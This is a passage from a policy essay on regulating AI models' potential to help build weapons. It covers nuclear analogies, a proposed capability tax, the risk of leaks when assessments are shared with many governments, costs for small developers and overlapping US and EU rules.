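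They also compare AI with physics degrees, which can help a country build weapons too, and point out that governments don't regulate degrees like weapons. This comparison seems weaker because a university takes years to train a limited number of physicists, while a model can answer a million people on its first day. Its developer can also change how it answers all of them. In June 2025, they were unsure whether the weapons risk was real or hypothetical. Uplift trials since then have had mixed results, so some uncertainty remains.

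The nuclear comparison can also be useful where AI and nuclear technology differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. She found that writers often use it as a source of warnings and ambitious ideas, which don't require the two technologies to be similar. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A forum on AI and weapons could fail for the same reason if Chinese developers saw it as an American project.

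Others would inspect the companies' processes instead of a material. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), by two contributors to the law and policy journal Just Security, argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

Pan and Cheng prefer a tax on each AI product, based on its assessed potential to help someone make a weapon. Companies could reduce the bill by funding non-proliferation work. The tax would reward developers for adding safeguards or restricting dangerous models. But the tax authority would need a reliable weapons assessment of every model, and companies would have a new reason to make sure their own tests found little, so the tax would work only with independent testing.

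### Sharing dangerous findings with many governments

A full weapons assessment describes what a model can do for an attacker, and some governments might want that information. The more bodies that receive the assessment, the more likely it is to leak. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 42% with 27 recipients (the number of EU member states) and 98% with 193 (the number of parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention).

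A sensible rule would send the full text of an assessment to very few recipients. The EU's code already does something like this, since companies give the model report to the AI Office and don't have to send it to each national government. Other governments could receive the conclusion, the method and a warning about which kinds of supplier or laboratory need better protection.

Reciprocity is another difficulty. Caroline Zier, who works on national security at OpenAI, urged caution in American talks with China: "Be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return". Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An agreement between rivals should probably start with information that is safe to share, such as how to grade a test or report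 an incident.

Keeping everything secret has drawbacks too. Hatz cites one study which found that Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and another which argues that secrecy can damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. These studies weaken the case for telling nobody, but they don't justify publishing dangerous details.

### Small developers and overlapping rules

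Employing four weapons specialists would cost about $1 million a year, which is negligible for a large developer but about a fifth of revenue for a company with $5 million in revenue.

The size limits in the laws protect small firms well, but a company's size is a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous. Unlike a ten-person firm that builds a customer service chatbot on someone else's model, a ten-person laboratory that trains a model on the genomes of human viruses needs to consult a virologist, and the general-purpose laws don't cover the laboratory.

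The duty could depend on the model's likely abilities. A small developer could answer a few questions about its training data and run a cheap public test, and would pay for outside experts only if the answers or scores were worrying. A government could pay for some of the experts' time, since the public gets most of the benefit.

Larger rivals may also welcome rules that only they can afford. Bogen co-wrote a paper that warns of such "regulatory moats". A large company's proposal deserves more trust if complying with it would cost smaller companies less.

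Businesses also worry about having to follow many different rules. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) that a patchwork of regulation is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants a single federal law that overrides state laws. The groups that wrote to the Senate instead want a federal minimum that states can exceed. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

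California, New York and the EU could remove much of the overlap in their rules on weapons assessments without weakening them. Developers can use the same tests and the same outside virologists for all three, and could file one detailed report if regulators agreed on a common format. A federal law that replaced California's SB 53 with a promise to "consider" outside testing would also reduce companies' paperwork, but the public would know less than it does now.
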